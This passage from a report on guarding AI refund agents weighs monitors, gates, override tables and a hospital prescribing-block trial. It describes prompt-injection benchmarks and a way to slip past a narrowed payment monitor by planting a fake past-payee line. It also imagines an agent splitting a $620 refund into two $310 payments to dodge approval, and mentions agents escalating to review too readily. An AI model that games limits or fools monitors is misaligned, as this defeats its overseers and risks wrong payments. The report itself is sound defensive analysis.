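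The agent completed 70.8% of ordinary banking tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, but there were only 48 runs in each condition, so the difference could be due to chance and may overstate how much that rule hindered the agent. The gate refused a legitimate action in only two of its runs. In another run, it stopped a refund that the agent was about to send to the wrong account.

### A monitor that flags almost every payment

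*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026) measured false alarms by running recordings of earlier agent runs through the monitoring engine MonPoly. Some recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text hidden in emails and files is meant to hijack an agent. Others came from STAC, a collection of tool-call sequences in which each call looks harmless but the whole sequence causes harm. MonPoly checked the recordings against five general rules, each of which required approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

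| Recordings | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack sequences | 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo runs with no attack | 123 | 29.3% |

The false alarms occur mainly because the user in AgentDojo gives one instruction and doesn't speak again, so every payment counts as unapproved and the rule flags it. On the banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of runs with no attack. The same rules would probably do better at a refund desk where customers confirm each change. The researchers found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of recorded τ-bench conversations, though they didn't measure false alarms there.

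Narrowing the payment rule to flag only transfers to people who hadn't appeared in earlier account data cut its false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24% of harmless runs. The narrower rule caught 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 runs from many models, the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none.

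But the narrower rule gave attackers something new to exploit. When the researchers planted a line in the recordings listing the attacker as a past payee, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed. They closed this gap by trusting a payee only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned the name. The fix caused no extra false alarms, so a rule can be made more precise without weakening it.

These recordings also contain far more attacks than any company is likely to see. If we count only successful attacks and harmless runs, the monitor raised 1,354 correct alarms and 36 false ones, for a precision of 97%. If one run in 100 were an attack, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 2%. The researchers therefore recommend using the general rules to choose which runs a person should review, not to block runs. Because they replayed old runs, they couldn't measure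 how many flagged tasks would have failed. An agent might have asked for approval and carried on.

### Four systems on the same runs

VIGIL, which lost the word "bulk", checks a whole run against rules drawn from the documentation of "skills", the add-on packages that agents use. Li and colleagues compared it in June 2026 with AgentSpec, with a model that read the whole run and judged it, and with Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls. They used 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 didn't. The last column below applies each system's rates to a setting where only one run in 100 breaks a rule:

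| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Compliant runs flagged, of 80 | Precision in the test | Precision at one violation in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 90% | 9% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 74% | 3% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 46% | 1% |
| Model as judge | 48 | 5 | 91% | 10% |

VIGIL caught by far the most violations, but it also flagged one in ten compliant runs, which would be a lot for a busy refund desk. The gap between its 8 false alarms and the judge's 5 is too small to mean much. The test also suited VIGIL, which was built to detect violations that depend on several steps, as many of these did. On two other sets of runs, where a single call was usually enough to reveal the violation, AgentSpec did nearly as well as VIGIL.

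All 47 of Progent's false alarms were legitimate calls missing from its lists of permitted calls. The refund company's transition table is also a list of what is permitted, but it is less likely to have this problem because it covers only 30 pairs of statuses, few enough for someone to consider each one. Progent's lists had to cover commands, file names and arguments, which have too many safe combinations to write down.

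Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs that used published skills from companies such as Nvidia and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them (77%) as real violations. At least 16% of the 216 runs broke a rule.

### What happened when a hospital blocked prescriptions

No study has yet followed real customers whose requests an AI agent's gate wrongly refused. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software has blocked doctors' orders for years. In 2010, Brian Strom, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania (not the Strom who worked on typestate), and colleagues published a randomised trial of one such block. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) explains more fully how the block worked.

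The trial randomly divided 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals into two groups. In one group, the software refused orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin. The researchers called this block "nearly" hard because a doctor whose patient urgently needed the antibiotic could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the doctor about the risk, as before.

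The block cut the share of orders that doctors repeated within ten minutes by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. Doctors didn't reorder the drug after 111 of 194 blocks (57%), compared with 20 of 148 cases in the other group (13.5%). Strom and Schinnar write that doctors facing the block were 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds of reordering.

Four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered a block got a drug they needed late or not at all. Two got warfarin late, one by one day and the other by three. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it to prevent infection. The hospital's ethics board, which had at first questioned whether it was fair to deny the block to half of the doctors, then stopped the trial early. The patients' records showed no infection or clot caused by the delays.

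The trial's measure of success hid these failures. A doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed counted as a good result, because the doctor hadn't reordered it. Similarly, if a company counts every blocked agent payment as a prevented violation, false blocks will make the gate look more effective.

The trial also suggests that providing a way around a block isn't enough. Staff could have phoned the pharmacy, yet patients still waited for days, presumably because nobody realised that the order had lapsed. Similarly, a blocked agent may tell a customer that a refund is impossible and close the conversation without anyone at the company learning of the problem. It would help if a person checked a sample of blocked requests every week, including those where the customer didn't complain.

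Other findings apply less well to agents. The block worked best in its first three months, then doctors reordered more often. A database trigger doesn't weaken this way because it doesn't depend on the agent's attention, but the managers who approve exceptions could become less attentive. The medical stakes are also different, and a doctor usually has better grounds for overriding a rule than an agent does.

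People also find ways around hard limits. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, a Yale review of 32 articles found that blocks worked better than dismissible warnings in three of four direct comparisons. But three of the ten studies that covered users' experience found poor acceptance. In one, staff stopped using a form that had a mandatory field. In another, they seem to have entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. An agent told to finish its task might do something similar, such as splitting a $620 refund into two of $310 to avoid needing a manager's approval. A company should look for such patterns after it introduces a limit.

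According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard blocks "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative, such as when a pregnant patient is prescribed a drug that causes birth defects.

### One refund that the table forbids

Suppose the company pays R-1042's $620 into a bank account that the customer has since closed. Two weeks later, the bank sends the money back. The company still owes the customer $620, but the refund's status is "paid", which is final, so the trigger rejects every change. The agent might open a second refund for the same order instead. The table would allow this, but the order would then have two refunds marked "paid", and the agent could also issue a second refund to a customer who already had the money.

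The company could add an "in review" status. The agent may move a paid refund into review, but only a person may move it out, to "approved" if the money came back or to "paid" again if it didn't. Once R-1042 is back at "approved", the agent can pay it to the new account. The extra status adds pairs of statuses to decide on and test. It also weakens a guarantee, because "paid" is no longer final and a refund can go from "approved" to "paid" twice. To prevent double payment, the move from "in review" to "approved" needs a guard that checks for the bank's record of the returned money.

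Review also takes staff time. If the company sent all 293 rejections from the earlier example to a person, and each took five minutes to review, the work would take about 24 hours for every 10,000 calls. Agents may also send difficult customers to review too readily, as Haiku did with transfers to staff in Sikaroudi's Concordat test.

### An override for one role

The company can instead leave the table alone and let a refunds supervisor permit a single exception. The database could store each exception as a row:

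```sql
CREATE TABLE refund_overrides (
  refund_id   text NOT NULL,
  old_status  text NOT NULL,
  new_status  text NOT NULL,
  reason      text NOT NULL,
  expires     timestamptz NOT NULL,
  granted_by  text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  used        boolean NOT NULL DEFAULT false
);
GRANT INSERT (refund_id, old_status, new_status, reason, expires)
  ON refund_overrides TO refund_supervisor;
```

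When the trigger finds no permitted move, it looks here for an unused, unexpired exception for exactly this refund and this change. If there is one, it marks the exception as used and lets the change through. The supervisor can't fill in `granted_by`, so the database records whose login granted the exception. The agent's login can't write to the table at all. (The trigger function has to run with its owner's rights so that it can mark the row.)

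For R-1042, the supervisor reads the bank's notice and permits one move from paid to approved, valid until the next evening. The rest of the table still applies, so the agent can't use this exception for any other refund. The main drawback is delay, such as when the only supervisor is on holiday and the customer has to wait.

Overrides can also become a habit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an estimate that doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which aren't clinically relevant. A supervisor who gets 30 requests a day, nearly all of them justified, will probably stop reading them closely. If one kind of exception keeps recurring, the company should change the rule. The supervisor also needs to see the bank's notice itself, because an agent's summary may be wrong.

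### Workflows with fewer fixed steps

A declarative workflow lists what must never happen and allows everything else, in any order. For refunds, one constraint might forbid payment without approval. Another could limit the total:

money already sent − money returned + new payment ≤ amount approved

For R-1042, this gives 620 − 620 + 620 = 620, so the software allows the second payment without a special status or a supervisor. If the bank hadn't returned the money, the sum would be 1,240 and the software would block the payment. This is a better rule than "paid is final" because it states what the company cares about.

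The drawback is that anything the company forgets to forbid is allowed. Unless somebody adds a constraint, an agent could approve a refund that a manager denied yesterday. Testing is also harder, because a tester has to try sequences of actions and not just 30 pairs. Li and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea of the trade-off. AgentSpec, whose rules describe forbidden actions, raised a quarter as many false alarms as Progent, which lists permitted calls, but it missed more than half of the violations. Progent missed nearly as many, so its extra false alarms came with only slightly better detection.

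The company could use both styles, keeping the transition table for ordinary refunds and using the constraint on totals to decide whether a returned payment may be sent again.

Case handling, another approach from workflow research, relies more on the person doing the work. A conventional workflow engine shows a clerk one task at a time, while case handling software shows the whole file and tracks progress by which information is present. Each step has separate permissions for doing, redoing and skipping it. At the refund desk, an agent might be allowed to make a payment but not redo one, while a clerk could redo a payment and only a supervisor could skip verification.

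Under case handling, a clerk who opened R-1042 would find the bank's notice, enter the new account and redo the payment, even if nobody had foreseen a closed account. But reading the file takes longer than pressing a button, and the company has to assign three permissions for every step. Redoing one step can also undermine another. For example, if the new account is in somebody else's name, the clerk should repeat the identity check, but the software may not require it. Case handling is probably worth the effort for disputes and complaints, which vary a lot, but not for routine refunds.

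### Trial runs

Before enforcing a new table, a company can run the check for a few weeks and only log what it would have refused. Suppose clerks have always dealt with returned payments by changing "paid" back to "approved". A manager can then see in the log that the table would have refused R-1042, and add a route for such cases before any customer suffers. Unlike replaying old conversations, as Yu and colleagues did, this lets staff look into each case while it is fresh.

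A trial run lets real violations through, so it is a poor choice for a company that is already losing money to fraud. Such a company could enforce the table on refunds above $500 from the first day and only log violations on smaller ones.

Rare exceptions may not turn up in time either. If one refund in 2,000 comes back from the bank, the chance that a trial of 1,000 refunds includes none is

(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

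A trial is much better at estimating how often the check will block legitimate calls overall. If the check wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate calls, a trial with 1,000 of them will usually estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. Like a replay, though, a trial can't show how the agent will react to a refusal.

### The cost of a false block against a wrong payment

A precision of 32% sounds bad, but whether it is acceptable depends on what each mistake costs. Let W be the cost of a wrong payment, B the cost of a false block and q the gate's precision. Blocking a flagged call is cheaper on average than allowing it if

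qW > (1 − q)B, or equivalently W / B > (1 − q) / q

At 32% precision, the right-hand side is 198 / 95, or about 2.1, so the gate is worthwhile if a wrong payment costs more than about twice as much as a false block. Suppose a wrong payment loses the company $620, and a false block costs $25 in extra support and goodwill. The 95 correct blocks save $58,900, while the 198 false ones cost $4,950. Even with 10 violations in 10,000 calls, where precision is 5%, the gate still saves slightly more than it costs. For a rule about the wording of internal notes, where both mistakes cost about a dollar, blocking would lose money at either level of precision.

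The same comparison applies to each extra check. Adding the model reviewer from *AgentTrust* would cause about 144 more false blocks for each extra violation caught, or about 44 on the study's second benchmark. A wrong $620 refund costs only about 25 times as much as a false block, so the reviewer isn't worth adding for refunds of that size, though it would be for $5,000 ones. In a pilot, the model reviewed only the actions that the rules had marked as doubtful. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added only about 30% of the extra false blocks, which works out to about 54 false blocks per extra violation caught on the first benchmark.

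Some published scores make an assumption about how serious a missed violation is compared with a false block, without making this clear. Li and colleagues rank systems by the average of two rates, the share of violations missed and the share of compliant runs flagged, and say this treats the two mistakes as equally serious. That is true only if violations and compliant runs are equally common. If one run in 100 breaks a rule, there are 99 compliant runs for each violation, so the average counts one missed violation as much as 99 false blocks. A company that weighs the two mistakes differently might prefer a different system.

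Having a person review a flagged call is often cheaper than blocking or allowing it. If a review costs R and the reviewer always decides correctly, review beats blocking when R < (1 − q)B and beats allowing when R < qW. With the figures above, those limits are about $17 and $201, so a five-minute review is easily worth its cost. Reviewers' mistakes lower both limits, and tired reviewers make more of them.

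The hardest part is estimating W and B accurately. The hospital trial recorded the harm from its false blocks but not how many dangerous bleeds the block had prevented, so Strom and Schinnar couldn't say whether it did more good than harm. A refund company is likely to have the opposite problem, because wrong payments show up in its accounts, whereas a false block mostly hurts the customer, who may shop elsewhere next time. A company that counts only its own support costs will set B too low and block too much.
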